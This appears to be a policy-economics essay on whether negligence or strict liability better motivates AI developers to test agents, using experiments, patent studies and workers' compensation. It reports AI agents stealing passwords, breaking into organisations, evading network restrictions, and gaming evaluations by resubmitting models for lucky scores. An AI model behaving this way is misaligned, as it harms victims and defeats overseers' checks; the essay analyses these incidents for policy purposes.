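Even a rich developer pays nothing if its victims cannot prove causation. Under negligence, victims must link the harm to the developer's carelessness as well as to its agent. If the developer skipped a month of testing, for example, the delivery company has to show that that month would probably have prevented the theft.

The tests would have prevented the theft only if four things had happened. The tests had to make the agent steal a password, a reviewer had to notice, the developer had to change the agent in response, and the change had to work against this particular theft. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four would be only 41%. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so the delivery company would lose.

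In the base example, documented testing cuts the risk from 10% to 6%, so it would have prevented 40% of the accidents at a company that did no testing. Adding depth cuts the risk from 6% to 3%, which prevents exactly half. If a court relied on these averages and required a more than 50% chance that the omitted precaution would have prevented the accident, it would never make a developer pay for omitting either one.

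Courts often accept less proof than this. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a naval hospital had prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. Her lawyers could not be sure that she would have survived the normal dose, but the court allowed the inference that the overdose caused her death. Ramakrishnan also cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain did not turn back for a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the crewman.

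Courts also often presume that people would have followed a warning if they had received one. They could similarly presume that an AI developer would have acted on a bad test result. The victim would then have to show only that better testing would have produced such a result.

But courts are more lenient toward victims when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz*, anyone could compare the prescription with the recommended dose. A jury has no recommended depth of testing to compare a developer's testing with, so courts may be least likely to extend this leniency to the victims who most need it.

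### Proof that the agent did it

Strict liability makes the missing test irrelevant, but the delivery company still has to prove that the developer's agent took the password. The company's server may record only that someone logged in with valid details, and the intruder could have been a person or another company's agent. The developer's logs could settle the question if they show what the agent did that weekend. OpenAI itself connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

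Suppose the developer can pay any award, but victims can prove its agent's role in only 30% of accidents without the logs and 90% with them. Under strict liability, giving victims the logs makes both precautions worthwhile for the developer.

| | Best choice under strict liability | Developer's bill | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logs | Neither precaution | $3.0m | $10m |
| Full logs | Both precautions | $5.7m | $6m |

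Society gains $4 million from the logs, while the developer loses $2.7 million. The developer may therefore prefer not to create the evidence, as with damaging research. A strict liability law would work better if it also required developers to keep logs for a fixed period, or presumed that the agent was responsible if the developer had not kept them. Keeping logs for a long time puts users' privacy at risk. CNA reports that state attorneys general have opposed the sale of user data, including children's chat records, in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

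Untraced harm affects incentives differently from insolvency. If a precaution cuts the harm from an accident from $100 million to $60 million, a developer with $30 million saves nothing, because it would lose all its money either way. A developer that can pay in full, but whose victims can trace only 30% of accidents to it, saves an average of $12 million per accident. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan analyse the two problems separately in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* and dispute the usual view that both matter less under negligence than under strict liability.

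Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could even make the agent's role in the harm harder to prove. Judges who see that a developer was careless may let a weak case on causation go to a jury. If carelessness no longer mattered, they might dismiss more of these cases. He calls this speculative, and judges might equally keep considering fault without saying so.

### Losses that the law does not compensate

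Some victims can prove every part of their claim and still recover little. The delivery company's loss is purely financial, so American courts might reject its claim under both negligence and strict liability. Courts also restrict claims for emotional harm, which matters for agents that talk to people for months. In most states, damages for a death cover mainly what the survivors lost, not what life was worth to the person who died. Weil notes that after the most extreme catastrophe, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

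A rich developer that owes only $30 million for a $100 million harm has the same incentive to take care as one that owns only $30 million. Compulsory insurance does not correct the rich developer's incentive, because a liability insurer pays only what the law requires its customer to pay. Legislators would have to change which losses developers are liable for. They could combine strict liability with Ramakrishnan's proposal, which would compensate financial losses from wrongdoing by agents and also covers emotional injury.

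Several modest gaps can together remove most of the incentive. Suppose an accident causes $100 million in harm, the law compensates $70 million of it, the developer can pay only $49 million, and victims can trace 70% of accidents. The developer then pays an average of $34.3 million per accident. Deeper testing would save the developer $1.03 million a year, barely more than its $1 million cost. Documented testing would save $1.37 million but cost $2 million, so a strictly liable developer would skip it.

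## Safety knowledge that benefits competitors

A strictly liable developer would do too little of some kinds of research, even if victims could trace every accident and recover all their losses. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its own agents cause, but doesn't reward it when a competitor uses its discovery to prevent other accidents. Economists call this benefit to others a knowledge spillover.

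### Four developers and one discovery

Suppose four developers sell similar agents, and each is strictly liable. Any of them could spend $5 million to find out why agents steal passwords, and the answer would cut expected harm by $3 million at each company that used it. If all four used it, they would save $12 million in damages, and society would be $7 million better off. But whichever company paid for the research would save only $3 million itself, so none of them funds it.

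Under simple negligence, a developer that already meets the standard of care would not pay even $100,000 for the research, whereas a strictly liable developer would pay up to $3 million.

The discoverer's choice changes if it can capture more of the benefit. The table assumes strict liability throughout.

| Situation | Discoverer's return on $5m | Does it do the research? | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
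| Four equal developers | $3m | No | $0 |
| One developer causes half the harm, and the others copy its finding | $6m | Yes | $7m |
| Discoverer keeps the finding secret and wins $3m of profit from rivals | $6m | Yes | −$2m |
| Discoverer licenses the finding to each rival for $1m | $6m | Yes | $7m |

A dominant developer does the research if it accounts for more than about 42% of the harm, because its own savings then exceed $5 million. Even for a dominant company, though, strict liability can do worse than negligence in some respects. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a monopolist developing self-driving cars, using figures from the US car market. In the model, strict liability that made the cars safer in the long run reduced early spending on safety and slowed their adoption. Negligence encouraged early spending without making the cars less safe later.

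Secrecy gives the discoverer a reason to do the research but wastes most of its value. Society spends $5 million on the research and avoids only $3 million of harm, not counting any gain from customers switching to the safer agent. Strict liability can encourage secrecy, because a rival without the finding pays $3 million more in damages and may have to charge higher prices. If the research cost only $2 million, all four developers might do it in secret and spend $8 million learning the same thing.

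Licensing avoids this waste. A strictly liable rival would pay up to $3 million for the finding, while a rival that owes no damages under negligence would pay nothing. Strict liability can therefore create a market for safety knowledge. But a rival will want to hear the finding before paying for it, and may not need to pay once it has heard it. A patent can solve this problem for some training methods, but not for facts about how agents behave, such as that they steal passwords when they fall behind on a sales target.

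Under negligence, publication can also raise rivals' costs by giving courts a new standard of care. Suppose each of three rivals would have to spend $2 million on retraining to use the finding. The discoverer spends nothing extra because it designed the method around its own model. If courts require the method, the rivals pay $6 million and save nothing in damages, because they owed none under the old standard. The discoverer gains if the rivals' higher costs bring it more than $5 million in extra profit. Society gains $1 million. Under strict liability, publication would instead help each rival, which would spend $2 million to avoid $3 million in damages. A company that wants to beat its rivals may therefore have more reason to publish under negligence.

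### What the economic models assume

Alfred Endres, an economist at the University of Hagen, has studied these incentives with co-authors, mostly for companies that pollute. Endres and Bertram (2006), in *The development of care technology under liability law*, left spillovers out. Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008), in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, added them and found that they distort the incentive to innovate. The distortion is smaller under negligence than under strict liability if courts set due care close enough to the "second-best" level, the best achievable given the distortion.

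Negligence could do better than strict liability in the four-developer example. Suppose each developer causes $10 million of expected harm without the finding and $7 million with it, and courts define due care as the level of safety that the finding makes possible. A developer that falls short of this standard pays for the whole $10 million, while one that meets it pays nothing, so a developer will spend $5 million on the research whether or not its rivals benefit. But the court would have to know what the research could achieve before anyone had done it. If the court awarded damages only for harm that the research would have prevented, the developer would owe $3 million and would not fund the research, just as under strict liability.

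*It's All in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2014) combines liability with a research subsidy. In its model, company i's technology is T_i = r_i + αr_j, where r_i is its own research, r_j is the other company's research, and α is the share that spills over. A strictly liable company counts what its research is worth to itself but ignores the benefit to the other company, which is α times what another unit of technology is worth to that company. A subsidy equal to the ignored benefit corrects how much research companies do under either liability rule, provided the government knows each company's research costs.

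In one of their numerical examples, with a 15% spillover, the best subsidy covers about 25% of research costs for the company that does research cheaply, but only about 6% for the other. The first company gets more because its discoveries spill over to a company with worse technology, which gains more from each improvement. Among AI developers, this could mean giving the largest subsidies to the leaders, which might be hard to defend politically.

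Strict liability cannot produce the best result if the government cannot tell the two companies apart and has to offer both the same subsidy. A "double negligence" rule, which sets standards for both pollution and technology, sometimes can. The company with lower research costs meets a demanding standard to escape liability, and the other finds it cheaper to fall short and pay damages. Endres and colleagues conclude that double negligence generally does at least as well as strict liability, because the government could always set a standard so tough that no company met it. Every company would then pay for its harm, as under strict liability.

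That conclusion depends on assumptions that fit AI agents poorly. It assumes that the government can observe each company's technology and knows how much knowledge spills over. It also assumes that the companies don't compete for customers, that their research always succeeds, and that they pay for all the harm they cause. If a court cannot judge how good a developer's propensity research is, it cannot enforce the technology standard. Endres and colleagues also note that standards far from the right level could make strict liability the better rule.

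Liability rules also affect whether a company shares a technology it already has. Endres and Friehe (2011), in *Incentives to diffuse advanced abatement technology under environmental liability law*, found that if the technology lowers the cost of each further cut in pollution, strict liability gives the right incentive to share it and negligence gives too weak an incentive. Negligence may do better if the technology makes small cuts cheaper but further cuts more expensive. An example might be an automated test that removes common failures cheaply but makes rare ones harder to find.

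Two related articles by Endres and Friehe add to the doubts about negligence. *Led on the Wrong Track?* shows that negligence can lead polluters to develop the wrong kind of technology, while strict liability leads them to the right one. *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law* studies two competing companies and finds that research incentives under negligence depend on details such as when the policymaker sets the standard. Nobody knows when courts will set a standard for AI developers.

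### Which safety work spills over

The four-developer example assumes that the finding is equally useful to everyone, but safety work varies widely in how much of it competitors can reuse. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Safety work | How much rivals can reuse | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company-specific monitoring | Little | It fits one company's logs, tools and staff |
| Interpretability | Some | Techniques carry over better than findings about one model |
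| Training methods | Often much | A published method may work on other models, but not always |
| Propensity findings | Much | A rival mainly needs to know what to look for |
| Shared test suites | Nearly all | Anyone can run them |

Safety researchers already reuse public tools and other organisations' models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The study used public benchmarks and Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in simulated conversations. The models it trained came from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI.

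The agents also borrowed ideas. 98% of their methods for addressing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, built on a training technique published in 2023. To make models resist harmful requests, they used a 2024 interpretability finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses. The researchers who made that finding received no payment from the developers whose models it later helped improve.

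Anthropic's researchers have given away other work that competitors can use. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that finds and fixes safety failures with little human help, and the researchers released its code. Anthropic has also published a finding that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. Any developer selling teams of agents can now test for that problem without paying for the research that discovered it.

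Training methods that work on one model do not always work on another. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), AI agents found a method that worked very well on small open models but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. A competitor would have had to pay for a similar trial to find out whether the method was useful.

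The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for precautions that are hidden from courts and useful mainly to the company that takes them, such as careful monitoring by skilled staff. Propensity research is just as hard for a court to judge but far more useful to rivals, so strict liability rewards a company for only part of its value. *Liability for Robots* (2021) proposes making manufacturers pay for accidents that happen without negligence, to give them a reason to develop safer robots. Each manufacturer would then have a reason to prevent its own accidents, but not those its research could prevent at other companies.

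Weil accepts that safety research has a public goods problem and suggests addressing it with prizes, other subsidies and government investment. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said he would want a company that doubted a system's safety to wait, perhaps six months, for better interpretability tools. Waiting would protect the public, but if all four developers waited for someone else to build the tools, they could wait much longer than six months.

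### Whether safety sells itself

Some alignment work needs less subsidy because it makes products better. Customers want agents that follow instructions and don't delete their photographs. In the example, if a safer agent earned the discoverer another $2.5 million from its customers, the discoverer's total return would be $5.5 million and it would do the research without a subsidy. Investors also see a market for this work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, would include venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions".

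Customers' concerns can change what companies invent. Brookings gives the example of CT scanners, where new information about risk may have affected manufacturers' incentives to innovate. But patients bear a scanner's risk themselves, while the furniture shop doesn't bear the delivery company's losses and might even prefer an agent that brings in more sales. Anthropic's finding about teams of agents suggests that usefulness and good behaviour can conflict.

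Commercial rewards also depend on staying ahead of rivals. If the other three developers copy the finding within weeks, customers no longer have a reason to pay the discoverer extra. A developer that does safety research to win customers therefore has a reason to keep the results to itself, and people harmed by its rivals' agents don't benefit. Public money is most useful for work that protects outsiders and that other companies can reuse.

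### Ways to pay for shared knowledge

A grant of just over $2 million would make the research worthwhile for the discoverer in the example. A grant equal to the full $9 million spillover would lead it to do any similar project that cost less than $12 million. Research grants also avoid some of the difficulty of subsidizing a model's useful answers, because a funder can choose among proposals. But a funder may have as much trouble as a court in judging how well a developer did the work, and may pay for research the developer would have done anyway.

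The Alignment Project started in 2025 with £15 million. In February 2026, the UK government announced that the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that 60 projects in eight countries had won the first grants. OpenAI put its contribution at $7.5 million and said that making advanced AI safe "cannot be achieved by any single organization". At the exchange rate implied by those two figures, the whole fund is worth about $36 million, enough to pay for seven projects like the one in the example.

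The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to UK AISI, so competitors already jointly fund some independent research. This funding is less dependable than the February announcement suggested. The government had promised a second round of applications, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

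A prize pays only for results, so the funder doesn't have to judge effort. It could go to the first method that reduces password theft on models from several developers, as measured by tests the contestants have never seen. Prizes suit known problems that can be measured well. They are harder to design for a failure nobody has discovered, and a badly chosen test would reward contestants for passing it without solving the problem.

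The four developers could also share the cost directly. Each would pay $1.25 million and save $3 million, but each would prefer to let the others pay. If one dropped out, the remaining three would pay about $1.7 million each, which is still worthwhile, and the fourth would get the finding free. A contract that denied the finding to non-payers would reduce this problem. Strict liability also helps, because a developer that owes no damages has little reason to join. Some companies may worry about competition law, though American law is fairly lenient towards joint research. It would be much stricter about an agreement between competitors to delay their products.

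An insurer that covered all four developers would save $12 million in claims, so it could profitably pay for the research. An insurer that covered two of them could too, since it would save $6 million, but an insurer that covered only one could not. Insurers that pool their risks, as American nuclear insurers do, could act like a single insurer. Premiums would have to fall slowly enough for the insurers to recover the $5 million cost of the research.

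A legal duty to share findings would spread knowledge quickly but could reduce how much companies discover. In the licensing example, the developer does the research because its rivals pay $3 million in fees. If the law made it share the finding for free, its return would fall to $3 million and it would not do the research. A duty to share works better for knowledge that companies acquire anyway, such as incident reports, near misses and warnings about dangerous behaviour. For expensive training methods, the law could instead require developers to license them at a reasonable price. Officials would have to set that price, and developers might need to withhold details that would help attackers.

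### If AI systems do the research

Automated research could reduce the problem by making discoveries cheaper. In the April study, nine copies of Claude tried to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers recovered 23% after seven days of work on the same task. The automated work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic published the code and data.

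Chen and colleagues reported lower costs in August. Running Claude cost about $4 an hour in computing for each agent, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours, so a full search cost at most about $960, not counting the hardware for training. For every kind of misbehaviour, the top-ranked method improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

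The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the humans tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score.

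A trial on a more capable model was also promising. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its work closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured only ten failures and did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

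If automation cut the cost of the password research from $5 million to $2 million, a strictly liable developer would do it for the $3 million saving alone. Under simple negligence, the developer would still not do the research. But cheaper research could also make negligence stricter, because a developer would find it harder to justify skipping a $1,000 search. Anthropic has released the software for others to use, so a plaintiff's expert could run a similar search and show the court the results.

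These savings depend on a good test. The agents improve a model by trying one method after another and checking the score, so they can do little about a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Failures that appear only after days of work would also take much longer to study. In its April study, Anthropic suggested that evaluation, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If so, developers may be able to fix known problems cheaply, while the expensive work that remains is building tests that every competitor can use.

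## What experiments and field studies show

The tables in earlier sections assume that a developer compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it saves. This is hard to test because researchers usually can't see a precaution that is hidden from a court. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, gave this as their reason for using a laboratory instead of company data. They knew of no study of environmental harm that compared how well liability rules work.

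### Students choosing how careful to be

One experiment involved 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany. The students did sums to earn their starting money, so that they would think of it as their own. The 30 best in each group of 32 went on to the main task. In each of up to ten rounds, a student decided whether to pay 1 token, worth about 17 cents, to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident wiped out the money of another student in the room.

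Under strict liability, the injurer had to compensate the victim. Under negligence, the injurer paid only if they had skipped the precaution in that round. A third group never paid. The victim lost 30 tokens in some sessions and 50 in others. Even with a 30-token loss, the precaution saved a strictly liable injurer 1.2 tokens in expected damages, more than it cost. The last column is calculated from the share of students who took care.

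| Rule | Predicted share taking care | Observed share | Implied chance of an accident per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% | 2.4% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% | 2.2% |

Both rules increased care, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But only 60 students faced each rule, and their choices varied so widely that negligence could be anywhere from about 17 percentage points better than strict liability to 9 points worse.

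In the underlying model the authorities cannot observe care, but in this experiment the computer applied the negligence rule to each student's actual choice without error. The experiment therefore compares the two rules for care that a court can verify, and does not test hidden care.

The group without liability gives a better clue about hidden care, because a precaution that no court examines brings no legal benefit. Students in that group still paid for the precaution half the time. Those who rated themselves as more selfish paid less often, and liability seems to have mainly changed the behaviour of selfish students. A developer under negligence might likewise do some hidden testing because its staff care about strangers. The analogy is limited, though, because the students were spending 17 cents and had no shareholders or competitors about to release a rival agent.

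In the 50-token sessions, injurers could not pay for the whole loss, and this made no significant difference to their care. This is weak evidence about judgment-proof companies, because the students always had at least 35 tokens and the model predicts that a strictly liable injurer stops taking care only below 25.

An earlier experiment favoured negligence. Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, let people choose how much care to take, not just whether to take it. According to Angelova and colleagues, people under negligence kept steadily to the standard of due care over 35 rounds if that standard was at or not far above the best level. Under strict liability, they took too much care in the early rounds and too little in the last ones. No participant suffered harm when an accident happened, and the experiment had no comparison group without liability.

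One possible explanation is that negligence gave people a level of care to aim for, while strict liability left them to work out the best level themselves. A large developer can hire people to do that calculation, but it can't look up the odds that its agent will steal a password. If its estimates are poor, its care under strict liability could be as erratic as the students' was. No care was hidden from the court in this experiment either.

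A direct test would need at least two precautions and a negligence rule that depended on only one of them. Suppose the chance of a 30-token loss is 9%, and each of two precautions costs 1 token and cuts that chance by 4 percentage points. A strictly liable student should buy both. Under negligence, the student should buy only the one the rule depends on. The results from Jena suggest that some students would buy the other too, and the experiment would show how many.

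Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Law and Norms*, found that people's choices fit a trade-off between their own gains, after paying any damages, and the uncompensated losses they caused to others. In the base example, deeper testing costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm. A developer under simple negligence that behaved like these people would test deeply only if it valued a dollar of a stranger's loss at more than 33 cents.

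People gave more weight to others when the experimenters introduced a liability rule, even one too weak to deter anyone, and there was some evidence that the increase was larger under strict liability than under negligence. Liability may therefore encourage a little hidden care even where that care brings no financial reward. If so, the simple model understates hidden care under both rules, and slightly more under strict liability. It is uncertain whether a company's choices shift in the same way, because the managers who set a testing budget may never think about the delivery company.

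In an experiment, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, studied two firms that jointly cause environmental harm and can each invest in reducing it. They compared two ways of dividing the damages between the firms, which is relevant when a developer and the shop using its agent both contributed to a theft. They did not compare strict liability with negligence.

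### When buyers cannot judge what they need

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a much larger experiment on markets such as car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. In the experiment, 936 students traded as buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller could tell which. If a buyer needed the expensive treatment and the seller gave the cheap one, the problem remained unsolved.

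In some sessions, a liability rule required sellers to solve the problem. In others, which the experimenters called verifiable, buyers could check which treatment they had received, and sellers had to charge the price for that treatment. The figures are from sessions where sellers had no competition and could not build a reputation.

| Condition | Share of possible gains from trade achieved | Buyers undertreated, among those needing the expensive treatment |
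|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | 81% | Impossible |

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability, because sellers could have attracted buyers by setting prices that earned the same profit on both treatments and so removed the temptation to cheat. Sellers hardly ever set such prices. The most common prices gave them a profit of 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, and many sellers chose the cheap treatment for the larger profit.

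The buyer in a verifiable session was like a jury with a developer's test log, since he knew what the seller had done but not yet whether it was enough. Making the seller responsible for the outcome worked far better than showing the buyer what the seller had done, which gives some support to liability based on results. However, the experiment's liability rule made bad outcomes impossible, while real strict liability only requires the responsible party to pay for them. The verifiable sessions also had no court that could award damages, so they did not test negligence.

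Market pressure did little to replace liability. Letting sellers build a reputation barely changed efficiency. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided too little. These buyers were paying customers, unlike the delivery company.

### Liability costs and research budgets

Field studies can examine real companies, though mostly through their spending and patents. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared what large American manufacturers spent on research in the 1980s with what they paid for product liability insurance. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, so a company that would otherwise spend 4% of its sales on research would spend 4.6%.

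Low to moderate liability costs encouraged innovation, but very high ones discouraged it. Liability costs were more strongly linked to research into products than to research into manufacturing processes, which makes sense if lawsuits increasingly challenged product designs.

This study examines differences in the amount of expected liability but does not compare the two rules. American product law in the 1980s mixed strict liability with tests close to negligence, so the 15% cannot be attributed to either rule. Viscusi and Moore also did not measure safety research separately, as Galasso and Luo (2019) point out in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*. A company might respond to lawsuits by studying how its products fail or by designing a different product. For AI developers, the useful finding is that more liability can increase research up to a point, though nobody knows how close they are to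 that point.

In a 2017 article, the same two economists, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, studied the effects of American state laws that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. States that passed such laws had significantly less patenting of medical devices afterwards, likely because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits have less reason to pay for safer devices.

Malpractice is a form of negligence, so this result counts against the idea that negligence gives companies no reason to innovate. It also suggests that liability for the business using an agent could affect the developer. If the furniture shop had to pay when its agent stole a password, it would pay more for an agent that didn't. But the study looked only at changes in the strength of one negligence regime, and it counted all device patents, not just those for safety. Patents are also public, so they are a poor measure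 of testing that a court cannot see.

Their 2018 article found the opposite effect. When companies that supplied polymers for medical implants faced a sudden increase in liability risk, they restricted supplies. Innovation in implants fell sharply, even though the implant makers' own risk had not increased. This study again concerns a change in the amount of liability, not in the rule.

The polymer suppliers resemble a developer whose general-purpose model is one component of many other companies' products. Suppose the developer earns $1 million a year from firms that build medical agents, and a new rule exposes it to $3 million a year in expected damages from those agents' mistakes. It could look for precautions worth more than $2 million a year, or it could stop selling to those firms. Ramakrishnan's worry that useful services could disappear is therefore a practical one. A developer is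 most likely to withdraw when it earns little from a use and can't control how other companies build on its model.

### Safety patents after the scanner accidents

The clearest evidence that companies will redirect their research comes from an episode in which liability law did not change. In October 2009, a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had used the wrong scanner settings and given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. News coverage of this and other overdoses made patients and hospitals more worried about radiation.

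Galasso and Luo compared safety patents, which covered controlling radiation, protecting against it and detecting malfunctions, with patents on other features of the same kinds of device, before and after the news. Safety patents more than doubled relative to the others. This comparison could exaggerate the increase if companies moved researchers away from the other features, but the finding also held with comparison groups that the news was less likely to affect. Applications to the US Food and Drug Administration to sell new radiation devices also increased, mainly for products with prominent safety features.

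Some of the inventions were simple, such as alerts that warned the operator of a high dose. Others revived a long-shelved method of constructing images, which was slower and gave poorer pictures but allowed much lower doses. Manufacturers across the whole industry responded, including those whose scanners had not been involved. Hospitals also did fewer high-radiation scans and became more likely to replace their CT scanners. Galasso and Luo conclude that customers had become willing to pay more for safety.

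An AI developer could respond in the same way to news of a break-in, by adding alerts or adopting a safer but slower design. The study measures inventions that companies patented or advertised, so it doesn't show whether a developer would also test more thoroughly. It also doesn't compare negligence with strict liability, and the risk was to the hospitals' own patients, not to strangers.

Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, emphasise that safety features also differ in how much they appeal to customers and how well they protect against lawsuits. A visible limit on an agent's access to passwords might attract customers and also protect the company in court. But a company could respond strongly to public concern and still neglect deep testing that customers and juries can't evaluate, because such testing might not help with either.

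### Workers' compensation

The closest thing to a large field trial of negligence against strict liability is American states' adoption of workers' compensation in the early twentieth century. Before that, an injured worker generally had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Under workers' compensation, the employer pays fixed benefits without proof of fault, but the worker usually gives up the right to sue for more.

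The results differ between industries. James Chelius (1976) compared the two systems for industrial accidents and found that the switch to workers' compensation reduced deaths. Price Fishback, an economic historian, found that the same switch was followed by more fatal accidents in coal mines. Miners worked in small groups spread out underground, which made them expensive to supervise. Once injured miners or their families could count on compensation, the miners had less financial reason to slow down and prop up the roof, and the company may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to watch everyone.

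Fishback's result fits the theory of hidden care, but the hidden precautions were the victims'. Negligence left more of the loss with the miners, whose precautions nobody could check. In a factory, the employer chose the machines and could watch the workers, so more of the important precautions were the employer's. Dari Mattiacci's principle is that the remaining loss should tend to fall on the party whose precautions are more important and harder to verify. It would predict different results in mines and factories.

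Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied a later period, when every state already had workers' compensation. They found that higher benefits went with fewer deaths at work, which suggests that employers spent more on safety when injuries cost them more. They compared different levels of benefits but didn't compare fault with no-fault payment, so their finding about modern employers and Fishback's about coal mines can both be right.

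Deaths are a useful measure because they reflect all the precautions that employers and workers take, including hidden ones. But for the same reason, a fall in deaths does not show which precautions improved. An employer might have fitted guards that any inspector could see, or trained its supervisors better.

The coal mine case is a reason for caution about strict liability for AI agents where victims' own security matters most and is hard to check. Full compensation might reduce the delivery company's care even more than it reduced the miners', since the miners were risking their lives. But the developer has far more control over its agent than a mine owner had over scattered miners.

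Workers' compensation also limits what the employer pays, and insurers often adjust premiums to reflect a company's injury record. A factory with hundreds of workers has enough minor injuries each year for that record to indicate how safe it is, but an AI developer would probably have too few serious accidents for that.

### What AI companies did after the 2026 incidents

The main lawsuits over rogue agents are still pending, so it is too early to compare developers' safety work before and after a damages judgment. The closest thing to direct evidence is how the companies responded to the incidents, and some of those responses were expensive.

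OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. In September it paused further work on its most capable models after another agent got around network restrictions. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, their work costs $75 million a year.

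No court had ordered either company to pay damages for these incidents, which shows that a developer may spend heavily on safety without a judgment against it. Both companies had reputations to protect with business customers and reason to expect tougher regulation. Many of their staff also believe that advanced AI is dangerous, and some might have left if the companies had carried on as before.

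Liability may still have played a part. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and a company that expects more lawsuits can gain from a pause because it may prevent accidents and provide evidence of care to show a jury. The threat of damages can affect spending long before anyone pays them. The pauses therefore show that other motives exist, but not how much each one contributed.

The students in Jena did not become significantly more careful after an accident, which was reasonable because they knew the odds, which never changed. But OpenAI learned from the break-in that its isolated test environment was much weaker than it had thought. A company that discovers a larger risk should take more care under either liability rule, so the pauses are not evidence for one rule over the other.

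They are also weak evidence about hidden care. A pause and the number of engineers a company reassigns are both easy to announce and fairly easy to verify, but the number doesn't show what work those engineers stopped doing. If some had been studying why agents misbehave, the company's security could have improved while its propensity research shrank. If they came from product teams, safety work as a whole would have grown.

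These other motives would make the effect of a new liability law hard to measure. Suppose a state adopts strict liability shortly after a major break-in, and a developer's safety team grows from 200 to 260 people. If the developer would have hired 40 of the new people because of the break-in alone, the law accounts for only 20. A researcher who compared only the team's size before and after the law would attribute all 60 hires to it, three times its real effect.

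Researchers usually deal with this by comparing companies that a law affects with companies it doesn't, as Galasso and Luo did with state malpractice laws. That is difficult for frontier AI because the few developers sell the same models in every state. A law in Rhode Island could change how a California company trains a model that everyone uses, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

It might be better to compare work on different harms at the same company. If a new law covered theft by agents but not accidental deletion of customers' files, researchers could see whether work on preventing theft grew faster. Like the comparison between safety patents and other patents on scanners, this would remove influences on the whole company, such as a change of chief executive. It would still fail if the law followed a famous theft, because the publicity would also draw attention to theft. Researchers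 would also need to know how good the testing was, as well as how many people were doing it. Embedded evaluators could record this in the same way at several companies, ideally starting before the law changed.
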